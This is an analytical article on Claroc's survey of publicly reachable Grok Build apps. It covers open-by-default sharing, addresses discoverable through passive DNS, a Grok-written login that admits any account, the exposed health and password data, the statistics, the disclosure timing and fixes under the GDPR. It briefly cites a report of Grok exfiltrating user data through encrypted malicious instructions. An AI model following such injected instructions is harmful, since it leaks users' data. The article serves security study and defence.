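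If the owner of the repair shop forgets to change the sharing setting, she will probably notice the mistake sooner when the default is "Only you" than when it is "Anyone with the link". With "Only you", the first mechanic to tap the link gets an error and tells the owner, who corrects the setting in a minute. With "Anyone with the link", all the mechanics get in and nothing seems wrong. A stranger can get in too and has no reason to report it, so the owner might not find out for months.

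A closed default is a nuisance for someone sharing a game, which could be open without harm. When an app holds customer records, that minute's nuisance is clearly better than an exposure that nobody notices. A company that can't tell in advance which kind of app its service is publishing has to weigh a small inconvenience to many people against serious harm to a few, most of whom may be customers or patients who never used the service.

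SpaceXSI could also have left all three options unselected and required people to pick one. People making games would have needed one extra tap. The company's argument about deliberate steps would have been much stronger, because one of those steps would have been a decision about access.

Januschewsky judges the default by the principle of privacy by default, which means that a product starts with its most privacy-friendly setting and users don't have to find it. Article 25 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation contains a version of this rule, which forbids making personal data accessible by default to an indefinite number of people without somebody's intervention.

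The article places this duty on the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For a repair list in the EU, that would normally be the shop, even though SpaceXSI chose the default setting. SpaceXSI may have its own duties as the data's host, but the shop's owner can't assume that a default setting meets the shop's legal obligations.

### The same test with ChatGPT

Claroc's comparison with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, helps to show that Grok Build's discoverable addresses and its default sharing setting are separate weaknesses. Outsiders could also discover the addresses of ChatGPT's apps, but its sharing panel started at "Only me". A service can therefore put an app's name in the hostname, as Grok Build does, and still keep the app private until its owner chooses to share it.

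henry counts the result as a win for ChatGPT, which is fair as far as the starting point goes. It doesn't establish that apps made with ChatGPT are safer overall. Some users will switch from "Only me" to a more open setting because they want to send their app to somebody, and a test of one app can't measure how often they do this or how many of them put private data in an app first.

Claroc also checked Grok's own "Only you" setting. After the researchers switched an app to it, henry reports, the server refused strangers both the page and the data behind it, so a stranger could not get the records by requesting them directly.

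So the access control worked when somebody turned it on. Calling the default "a flaw" could wrongly suggest that visitors had bypassed it, when it was off by default. henry describes testing the "Only you" setting, which shuts out colleagues as well as strangers. A team would also need a test of "Invited users", which henry doesn't mention.

### Claroc's two test apps

Some owners may also try to protect an app by asking Grok to write a login into it. Claroc built two apps with invented data to see what access controls Grok would produce.

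One was a contact list that visitors could add entries to without signing in, according to Popular AI. That would be normal for a contact form on a public website, but in a list that a business works from, it lets outsiders insert false information. If the repair list accepted entries in this way, a stranger could add a repair that nobody had ordered, and a mechanic might waste time looking for the bicycle.

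The other app was a customer list for a sales team of four. Grok gave it a login that accepted Google and X accounts. When the researchers read the code, they found that the app handled the steps of the login in the wrong order:

1. The visitor signs in, and Google confirms that they control the account.
2. The app adds that account to the team.
3. The app checks whether the account belongs to the team.

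The third step can never block anyone, because the second step has just made the visitor a member. henry compares this to adding someone to a group chat and then checking whether they are in the group. The researchers confirmed the fault by signing in with an uninvited Google account. They could see all the customer records, and they changed one and deleted another.

The login check authenticates visitors but doesn't check whether they are authorized to use the app. To admit only the team, the app would need a list of members that exists before a visitor arrives and that signing in doesn't change.

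Many websites create a user record the first time somebody signs in. This is correct for an online shop or a discussion forum, because anyone is allowed to join. Grok may have used the same pattern in an app for a closed team, where it removes the restriction the login was supposed to enforce. This is only a possible explanation, because the code doesn't show how Grok arrived at it.

An owner could easily miss the fault. The app has a sign-in page, its code contains a membership check, and the login works for the owner and the rest of the team. But all of those accounts should get in. The fault shows only when someone tries an account the app should refuse, and an owner who has just seen the login work may not think to do that.

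How much a faulty login matters depends on the app's separate access setting. The table applies when SpaceXSI's server enforces each setting correctly and the visitor already has the app's address.

| Access setting | Login inside the app | Who can reach the records |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with the link | None | Everyone |
| Anyone with the link | Accepts any account, as in Claroc's customer list | Everyone who signs in with an accepted account |
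| Anyone with the link | Checks each account against the owner's list | People on that list |
| Invited users | None | People the owner invited |
| Only you | None | The owner |

The setting in the second row is hardly safer than the one in the first, because a stranger can create a free Google account in a few minutes. Requiring a login may also give the owner more confidence than having none. With "Invited users" selected, the server should block uninvited visitors before they reach the faulty login, so the coding mistake would do much less damage.

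The default sharing setting and the login can therefore make each other worse. Someone who has asked for a staff login has a plausible reason to leave "Anyone with the link" in place, because they want staff to be able to reach the app and expect the login to keep everyone else out.

Two apps are too few to show how common these faults are. Only the customer list had a team login, so the sample for that mistake is a single app. If Grok made the same mistake in one of every twenty team apps, a single test would have a 5% chance of finding it. Code generators can also produce different programs from similar prompts, or even from the same prompt. A useful estimate would require building many team apps from varied requests and trying an uninvited account on each.

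Claroc couldn't get that estimate from the apps it found online without breaking into other people's data. Popular AI reports that the researchers changed records only in their own two apps, and say they did not sign in to anyone else's or use any credentials they found. They were right to limit themselves this way, but as a result nobody outside SpaceXSI knows how many of the published apps with a login would let in an uninvited account, or how many of the open ones would let a visitor change their records.

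An earlier case makes the problem look less peculiar to Grok. KIberblick describes apps that exposed data because people had built them with AI tools on Supabase, a database service, without access rules. Those apps too could run as their owners expected, even though nothing in the rules kept outsiders away.

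## What Claroc measured and what was exposed

Claroc needed a survey to find out how many published apps strangers could open, because its two test apps could only show how Grok's code fails. The company collected hostnames under grok.me from passive DNS records and tried nearly all of them without signing in. The percentages below are based on the counts in Popular AI.

| Step | Number | Share |
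|---|---|---|
| Hostnames identified | 43,601 | |
| Addresses tried | 43,551 | 99.9% of the hostnames identified |
| Apps still online | 37,571 | 86.3% of the addresses tried |
| Apps that opened without sign-in | 35,578 | 94.7% of the apps online |
| Apps that required sign-in (error 401) | 1,993 | 5.3% of the apps online |

The other 5,980 addresses that Claroc tried no longer led to a live app. Some owners had probably unpublished their apps or moved them to new addresses. If any of those apps had once shown private data, Claroc did its survey too late to count them.

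About half of the names consisted of four random words, according to Januschewsky. The rest may include shorter random phrases and names that owners chose.

### The base of the 94.7%

The 94.7% is a share of the live apps that Claroc found and tried. Popular AI notes that the total number of Grok projects is unknown, so nobody can say what share of all projects was open. These counts exclude, for example, projects that their creators never published.

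Some news reports applied the percentage to the wrong total. The summary line of 凤凰网科技's article applies it to all 43,551 addresses tested, though only 81.7% of them opened. KIberblick uses the correct total in its text, but its subtitle says 95% of the web apps people had built and published with Grok were open.

The true share for all published apps may be lower, because Claroc found its sample through passive DNS, which records a hostname only when someone looks it up on a contributing network. People on many networks may open an app whose link is shared in a group chat, while an app set to "Only you" may get visits only from its owner's devices. Open apps are therefore more likely to appear in the sample.

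Suppose people had published 800 open apps and 200 restricted ones, and the records contained 90% of the open apps but only 40% of the restricted ones. A researcher would find 720 open apps and 80 restricted ones, and would report that 90% were open when the real share was 80%. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside SpaceXSI can work out the size of the real effect. A search under grok.me can also miss apps that people visit only through the owner's domain.

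Apps that load normally and then show their own login page probably count as "open". Claroc's two groups add up exactly to the number of apps online, which leaves no third group for such apps, and error 401 comes from SpaceXSI's server, not from the code Grok wrote. If Claroc did count them as open, 35,578 is the number of apps that SpaceXSI's server delivered to strangers, and a stranger could read the records of fewer apps.

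### How Claroc assessed the contents

Claroc combined automated screening with manual review. Looking through all 35,578 apps by hand would take one person about 30 working weeks at two minutes per app. According to henry, an AI model screened the apps, and a sample was then checked manually. According to KIberblick, Claroc extrapolated the number of apps with private data from a sample.

Claroc published three estimates:

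- About one in ten open apps contained internal or sensitive information, which would be roughly 3,600 apps.
- Between 650 and 800 apps held private data, or 1.8% to 2.2% of the open apps.
- About 2% of the open apps, or roughly 700, contained material that Claroc rated high or critical in severity.

Adding these figures together would count some apps more than once. The second and third estimates are almost equal and may include many of the same apps, but they measure different things. For example, a confidential sales plan can be a serious leak even if it says nothing about a private person, and a sports club's list of members' first names is private but hardly critical. Both groups probably fall mostly within the one in ten.

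The range of 650 to 800 is surprisingly narrow for an estimate from a sample. If Claroc had simply drawn open apps at random and read them, the number it needed would follow from the standard formula

n₀ = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share of apps with private data, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Taking the middle of the range, 725 apps, gives a p of about 2.04%. A margin of 75 apps either way gives a d of about 0.21%. The result is roughly 17,300 apps, or about 11,600 after a correction for the limited number of open apps. It is unlikely that anyone read that many by hand.

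Reviewers can get a narrow range by reading far fewer apps if a model screens them first. If a model flagged 1,000 apps, and reviewers read 200 of these at random and found private data in 145, they would estimate that 725 of the flagged apps hold private data, with a margin of about 55 either way. Claroc may have done something similar, although KIberblick and henry give neither the sample size nor the sampling method.

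A calculation like this corrects for false alarms but not for apps that the model missed. In the same example, the model cleared 34,578 apps. If 1% of those held private data, there would be about 350 more exposed apps, nearly half of the original estimate. To detect them, the reviewers would have to read a sample of the cleared apps too. If Claroc checked only flagged apps, the real number could be well above 800.

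It could also be lower, because an app can be full of made-up records. Someone trying out a customer list may ask Grok for a few dozen fictional customers to see how the page looks. A model may misclassify these as real people, and a human reviewer can't always tell the difference either.

### What the open apps contained

Employees of SpaceXSI and X had made 24 of the open apps, which SpaceXSI later took down. One, a confidential onboarding plan for the team that sells to large companies, included the addresses of internal systems. Another was a map of sales territories covering 594 "strategic accounts", the customers and prospective customers the company considers especially important. Januschewsky writes that it also showed the deals the sales staff still hoped to close. A competitor could have used the map to learn which customers SpaceXSI was pursuing.

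The staff apps also included reports on advertising campaigns and eight advertising proposals from X. One proposal was for a US federal agency and carried a confidentiality marking. An employee might plausibly share a proposal by secret link because the recipient works elsewhere and may not have a Grok account. The employee may have chosen "Anyone with the link" on purpose without wanting a rival agency to read the offer.

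Claroc also identified material from 30 other organisations. Januschewsky reports that 26 of them have more than 1,000 employees and that six are in the Fortune 500, a ranking of the largest American companies by revenue. A logo or a well-known name makes a large company easy to recognise, whereas the bicycle shop's repair list might contain nothing that identified the shop, so these numbers don't mean that large companies were the main victims. The full number of organisations is probably higher, since the 30 are only those Claroc managed to identify.

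An organisation's presence in this group also doesn't mean its management had approved Grok Build. A single employee with a personal account or an outside contractor could have put the material online.

KIberblick says that Claroc did not name the 30 organisations. But henry names Tesla and describes a scorecard from one of its service centres, with the names, productivity and bonuses of 22 technicians. henry's headline claims a complete exposure of pay and performance data at SpaceX and Tesla, which a scorecard for 22 people doesn't support.

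Some of the most sensitive material came from health care and the emergency services. One app contained a hospital group's roster of more than 3,500 employees. Another contained an intensive care briefing on one patient, with laboratory results, imaging and ventilation details. Claroc also found a fire service's shift schedule, and 凤凰网科技 also reports that job applicants' names and e-mail addresses were exposed.

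The number of exposed apps is a poor measure of how many people were affected. In the hospital examples, the roster covers thousands of people and the briefing covers one patient, but each counts as one app. The exposure is much more serious for the patient than for an employee listed on the roster. The patient and most of the employees probably had no say in how the apps were published.

A contractor's timesheet app exposed the passwords for all 18 of its accounts. They were in plain text in the script that the app sent to every visitor's browser before login.

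Eighteen accounts is far fewer than the 3,500 people on the roster, but leaked passwords can do damage outside the app. Many people use the same password for several services, so a timesheet password may also open an e-mail account. If a stranger has already copied a password, closing the app doesn't protect its owner, who has to change it everywhere they used it.

### Public on purpose or by accident

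Most of the open apps were games, calculators and landing pages, which advertise a product or collect sign-ups. Many of their makers probably wanted strangers to visit. The headline of The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026) calls all of them "exposed", which is misleading for a trivia game that its maker is happy to share. *35,000 Grok Apps Accessible Without Login* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes them more accurately, without implying that every app leaked data.

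A dispute about other app builders in May 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether an app was made public on purpose. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) covered the security firm RedAccess's findings about apps that people had made by describing them to an AI. Base44, one of the builders, replied that two of the allegedly exposed apps had been "deliberately set to public by their owners" and complained that RedAccess had withheld the addresses Base44 needed to investigate. Lovable, another builder, said the report it received contained no addresses or technical details it could act on.

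Base44 had an interest in blaming its users, and two apps are a small part of any large survey. But the objection also applies to Claroc's counts, because the 35,578 include both owners who overlooked the access setting and owners who chose it, in unknown proportions.

The 1,993 restricted apps don't show how many owners changed the setting, because some accounts may have started at "Only you" rather than "Anyone with the link". SpaceXSI says its employees' accounts did, and Claroc checked the default in only one paid account. Even a firm count of the owners who changed the setting wouldn't show what the others wanted.

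The app names are weak evidence of whether owners meant to leave their apps open. An owner who replaced the random phrase with a name of their own must have paid some attention to the publishing form, which also contains the access setting. If owners chose many of the names that lack four random words, then many people edited the address and left the app open. They may have wanted an open app, or they may have overlooked the access setting next to the address.

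Better evidence would have to come from SpaceXSI's records or from the owners. The company could check whether an owner opened the list of access options before publishing, if its software records this. Researchers could also ask a random sample of owners about who they thought could open their apps. Even owners who chose the setting deliberately would be worth asking, because some may not have known that strangers could find the address.

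It is very unlikely that anyone wanted the intensive care briefing or the timesheet passwords to be public. Intent is much harder to guess for the internal material in the wider group of one in ten. A reviewer might think a company's event schedule or draft price list was internal even though its owner didn't mind outsiders reading it.

### Claroc's interest and its conduct

Claroc sells security services for AI-built apps, so it benefits when readers find its results alarming. This incentive matters more for some of its figures than for others.

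The counts required little judgment, since a server either sends the app or returns an error. KIberblick also notes that Claroc disclosed its method, so others can check it for mistakes. SpaceXSI's reported reply doesn't include a competing count. The company also took down all 24 staff apps, which gives some outside support to the claim that its employees' apps had been open.

The estimates depend much more on Claroc, whose researchers decided what counted as sensitive and which cases were critical. A security company has a commercial reason to draw those categories broadly. But Claroc also said plainly that most of the open apps were harmless and put the serious cases at about 2%, which suggests it wasn't only trying to alarm people with the figure of 35,578.

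Outsiders mostly cannot verify Claroc's claim that it did not sign in to anyone else's apps or touch their data, although SpaceXSI could check some of this against its server logs.

The researchers did not try the 18 passwords, so they could not say whether any still worked. Trying them would have meant logging into strangers' accounts to confirm a danger already clear from the code.

Despite this restraint, Claroc still saw private information. Someone had to read at least part of the intensive care briefing to identify it, and the screening software processed many more pages than the reviewers did. If the screening model ran on another company's servers, text from private apps went to that company too. Claroc probably could not have estimated the amount of private data without looking at some of it, but a patient might reasonably object to being included in the sample.

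Claroc documented that strangers could open the apps, but Popular AI points out that it is still unknown whether anyone else collected the data. A passive DNS record doesn't show who opened an app or what they did next. SpaceXSI's server logs may show which apps had visitors from unexpected places, but a stranger would often look the same in those logs as a colleague working at home.

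## Disclosure, SpaceXSI's response and the available fixes

Claroc first reported the open apps to SpaceXSI on Sunday, 8 November 2026. It reported 22 more apps made by staff on Monday and published its findings on Tuesday, according to Popular AI. The final count of staff apps was 24, so the first report probably covered two of them.

According to KIberblick, Claroc sent both reports to the address in SpaceXSI's security.txt, a small text file that a company puts in a standard place on its website to tell outsiders where to report security problems. The format, published in 2022 as RFC 9116, requires a contact and an expiry date, and the date helps researchers judge whether the contact is still current. Researchers can use the file instead of going through customer support, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will read their messages promptly.

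Claroc had no direct reply by the time it published, although SpaceXSI did give a journalist its statement defending the publishing process.

### What SpaceXSI changed

After Claroc got no answer, one of its leaders tagged Elon Musk and a Grok manager in a post on X, according to Januschewsky. SpaceXSI then took the 24 staff apps offline. 24 Канал reports that Claroc believes the post prompted the takedown. The timing is consistent with that, but SpaceXSI's security team may already have been working through Monday's list.

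Other users' apps reportedly stayed online. SpaceXSI could close its own staff's apps without asking permission, while many customers wanted strangers to visit theirs. That is a fair reason not to shut down all 35,578 apps at once, but it doesn't explain why the company would not write to the owners. Januschewsky, citing the news site The Decoder, says SpaceXSI did not promise to contact them.

Claroc has been writing to affected organisations since 10 November. Some quickly restricted access, according to 24 Канал. But Claroc can write only to organisations it has identified, whereas SpaceXSI knows which account published each app and could message every owner.

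The last known state of the apps dates from 12 and 13 November. Popular AI wrote on 12 November that available reporting had not established that the sharing defaults had changed across the platform or that the other exposed apps were secure. 凤凰网科技 reported the same day that there was no announcement about other users' apps. A day earlier, Punto Informatico had written that it was not known whether SpaceXSI would inform the affected users or change how it generates addresses.

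It is unclear whether the company did any of this later in November, or whether a regulator has taken up the case. Ireland's data protection authority opened a large inquiry into X over Grok in February 2026, months before the app builder launched, so that inquiry began over a different issue.

### Two days' notice

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the company time to fix it before publishing. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles such reports for many companies, normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. These policies bind only the organisations that set them, and CERT allows earlier publication in serious cases. Still, two days is very short by comparison.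 Claroc had given Meta ten days in October.

Deadlines of several weeks mainly suit software that runs on customers' machines, because the maker has to write a fix, test it and get customers to install it. SpaceXSI runs the servers that deliver Grok Build apps and could close an app in minutes. A shorter deadline was therefore reasonable, but the company still had to read the report, confirm it and decide what to do about thousands of customers' apps, and it had one full working day between the first report and publication to do so.

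The best argument for publishing quickly is that owners could act as soon as they knew. People who use faulty software often have to wait for a fix, but the owner of the repair shop could close the list in a minute. Until then, it stayed open to anyone who thought to use Claroc's method, and Claroc's report on Muse had drawn attention to passive DNS three weeks earlier.

Waiting might not have produced a fix either. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) describes a different Grok flaw that still exposed users' data on 20 August, although the company had known about it since June. Meta had suspended sharing in Muse only after a reporter asked about it.

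Publishing the report also carried a risk, because Claroc described a search method that anyone could repeat while the apps were still open. Owners had to come across the news, realise that it concerned their own app and change the setting, whereas someone who wanted to collect data only had to read the report. The patient in the intensive care briefing could neither change the setting nor stop anyone from collecting the data.

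The short notice given to the affected organisations is harder to defend. Claroc started writing to them on the day it published, according to KIberblick; Radar Digital says only that the notifications had begun by then. A hospital that got its message on Tuesday had to close its app while the report was circulating. Claroc could have written to the 30 organisations first and published a week later. This would have delayed the warning for everyone else, but given the organisations with some of the most sensitive apps time to close them.

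Claroc could also have told Grok Build users on 10 November to check their access settings without explaining how it had found the apps. Project Zero began testing a similar approach in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the product and the company but gives no technical details. Anyone who remembered the Muse report could still have guessed Claroc's method, and readers could not have checked its counts, but the approach would have given owners some time with little downside.

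### What SpaceXSI could change

Several changes would have reduced the exposure, but they deal with different parts of the problem.

| Change | What it would stop | What it would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Private default | Owners opening an app to strangers by leaving the form as it is | Owners choosing an open link for convenience |
| Invitations | Strangers opening the app, even with its address | Invited people copying the data or passing it on |
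| Longer random phrase | Guessing | Finding the phrase in a DNS record |
| Secret in the path | Finding working links through passive DNS | Forwarding, search indexing and copies in browser histories |
| Automatic expiry | Visits to apps that their owners have forgotten | Copying before the link expires |
| Warning at publication | Some mistakes by owners who think only recipients can find the link | Owners clicking past it |

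A new default would be quick to introduce and would break nothing, because it would apply only to apps published afterward. It would therefore leave the apps that Claroc found open. To protect those, SpaceXSI would have to switch them to "Only you" and send each owner a message with a button for reopening the app. Games and booking pages would stop working until their owners responded, and some owners would never respond.

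The company could limit this damage by starting with the apps most likely to hold private data, such as those whose code contains passwords or long lists of e-mail addresses. To find them, it would have to scan customers' apps, and some customers might object. But the apps are already on SpaceXSI's servers, and an automatic scan intrudes less than a stranger reading the records.

Moving the secret into the path would protect existing apps only if their old links stopped working. Websites that change their addresses usually forward visitors from the old ones to the new ones, but if SpaceXSI did this, anyone who had found an old hostname would be sent to the new secret link. The owner of the repair shop would therefore have to send the mechanics a new link.

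Grok Build already offers invitations, so the useful change would be to make them nearly as easy to use as an open link. A mechanic could tap the link in the group chat, sign in and ask for access, and the owner could approve the request from a phone. The owner would not have to collect addresses beforehand and would have less reason to choose "Anyone with the link". Invitations would still be a poor choice for a public booking page, because the owner doesn't know in advance who will visit it.

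Link expiry could have reduced the exposure of older apps. The app builder had been available for 105 days when Claroc published. If links had expired after 30 days, every app published before 11 October would have been closed by then unless its owner had renewed the link. A reminder a few days before the deadline would let the repair shop keep its list available without interruption. But some owners who had carelessly published an open link would also renew it without thinking.

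Januschewsky notes that in 2025 the Grok chatbot's share button gave no warning that conversations could become searchable. A warning in Grok Build would need specific wording, because "your app will be public" would be too vague for an owner who thinks of a link as private. A better warning would be "People can find this address even if you never send it to them."

People stop reading a warning that appears every time they publish. The warning would work better if it appeared only when the app seemed to contain private data, and if it quoted an example, such as a customer's phone number from the repair list. A check at publication would miss records that users add afterward, unless the software checked again later.

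None of these changes would fix a login that admits any account, like the one in Claroc's customer list. SpaceXSI could test for that fault before publication by signing in to a copy of the app with an uninvited account. If that account can see any records, Grok could rewrite the login and run the test again. The test would have to use made-up records so that a faulty app could not expose or delete real ones.

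Of the fixes for new apps, a private default would probably do the most good for the least work. For apps already online, messaging every owner is more urgent, and SpaceXSI could do that without changing any code.

### What an app's owner can do

Owners can act without waiting for SpaceXSI. Popular AI advises them to start by listing the apps they have published and the data each one holds. The list should include early attempts. The owner of the repair shop, for example, may have published a trial version in August, replaced it a week later and forgotten it. That version may still show August customers' names and phone numbers.

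Owners should immediately set any app with private data to "Only you", even if the people who use it lose access for an afternoon. Owners can then work out who needs access and switch the app to "Invited users".

The owner can test the new setting by opening the app in a private browser window while signed out. In an ordinary window, the browser may still be signed in to the owner's account, so the app could open even if the setting works. Popular AI recommends checking that the data is protected as well as the page. This may take a developer's help, since an app can load its records from a separate address that visitors never see.

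If the app has its own login, the owner should also test it with an account they control but have never invited. Claroc gives organisations the same advice, according to KIberblick. Owners should run these tests only on apps they own or manage.

After closing public access to an app, the owner still has to replace any exposed passwords. Axios warned in July that developers might have to do the same after Grok Build uploaded their code.

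The order of the steps matters. If the owner changes the password while it is still written into an open app's code, the app may simply send the new one to the next visitor. It is safer to do this:

1. Close the app.
2. Remove the password from its code.
3. Change the password at the service it belongs to, and anywhere else someone used it.
4. Sign out all existing sessions, if the service allows it, because a stranger who has already logged in may otherwise stay logged in.

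If the app needs the new password or key to reach another service, the owner should put it in Grok Build's separate key store, not back in the code.

Copies are easy to overlook. An owner who exported the project to GitHub may have a second copy of the password there. Another user may have adapted the app while it was open, and that copy could contain any records written into the code. The owner can't close that copy and would have to ask the other user or SpaceXSI to remove it.

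A larger organisation may not know which apps exist. KIberblick passes on Claroc's advice to find out which AI app builders employees use, and to search the apps' scripts for names, e-mail addresses and passwords. Employees will probably answer more honestly if they don't get into trouble for admitting to an app.

### The 72-hour rule

An organisation covered by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may also have to report the exposure. KIberblick writes that an open app containing personal data is a data breach, which the responsible organisation must assess. Under Article 33, that organisation must notify its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

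The 72 hours start when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, regardless of when the app went online or Claroc published a report. Under European guidance, an organisation is aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data, which leaves time for a short investigation. Weekends count, so if the repair shop gets a message from Claroc on a Friday afternoon and confirms within the hour that the list was open, it has until Monday afternoon.

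Three days may be too short to find out who visited the app, so the organisation can send what it knows and add details later. If it misses the deadline, it has to explain the delay.

Whether the repair shop must notify anyone depends on what the list contained and who could have used it. Names and phone numbers are less sensitive than medical records, but a fraudster could use them to pose as the shop and ask customers to pay for a repair. The owner can't dismiss that risk just because nobody has complained. SpaceXSI's server logs could help the owner judge that risk, if the company is willing to share them. The shop has to keep a record of the breach even if the owner decides it doesn't need to notify anyone.

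The intensive care briefing is a much clearer case. A hospital under EU law that had published it would almost certainly have to notify the authority. Under Article 34, it would usually have to inform the patient too, because exposing such detailed health data is likely to create a high risk.

The regulation generally covers organisations established in the EU, and some outside it that offer goods or services to people there. It doesn't apply to purely personal or household use, such as a family's private list of birthdays.

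Article 33 also requires companies that handle data on another organisation's behalf to tell that organisation about a breach without undue delay after becoming aware of it. If SpaceXSI has this role for a European shop's app and knows that strangers could open the customers' records, it would probably have to tell the shop. SpaceXSI may not be able to tell from Claroc's report alone which apps exposed such records, since most of the open apps held nothing private.
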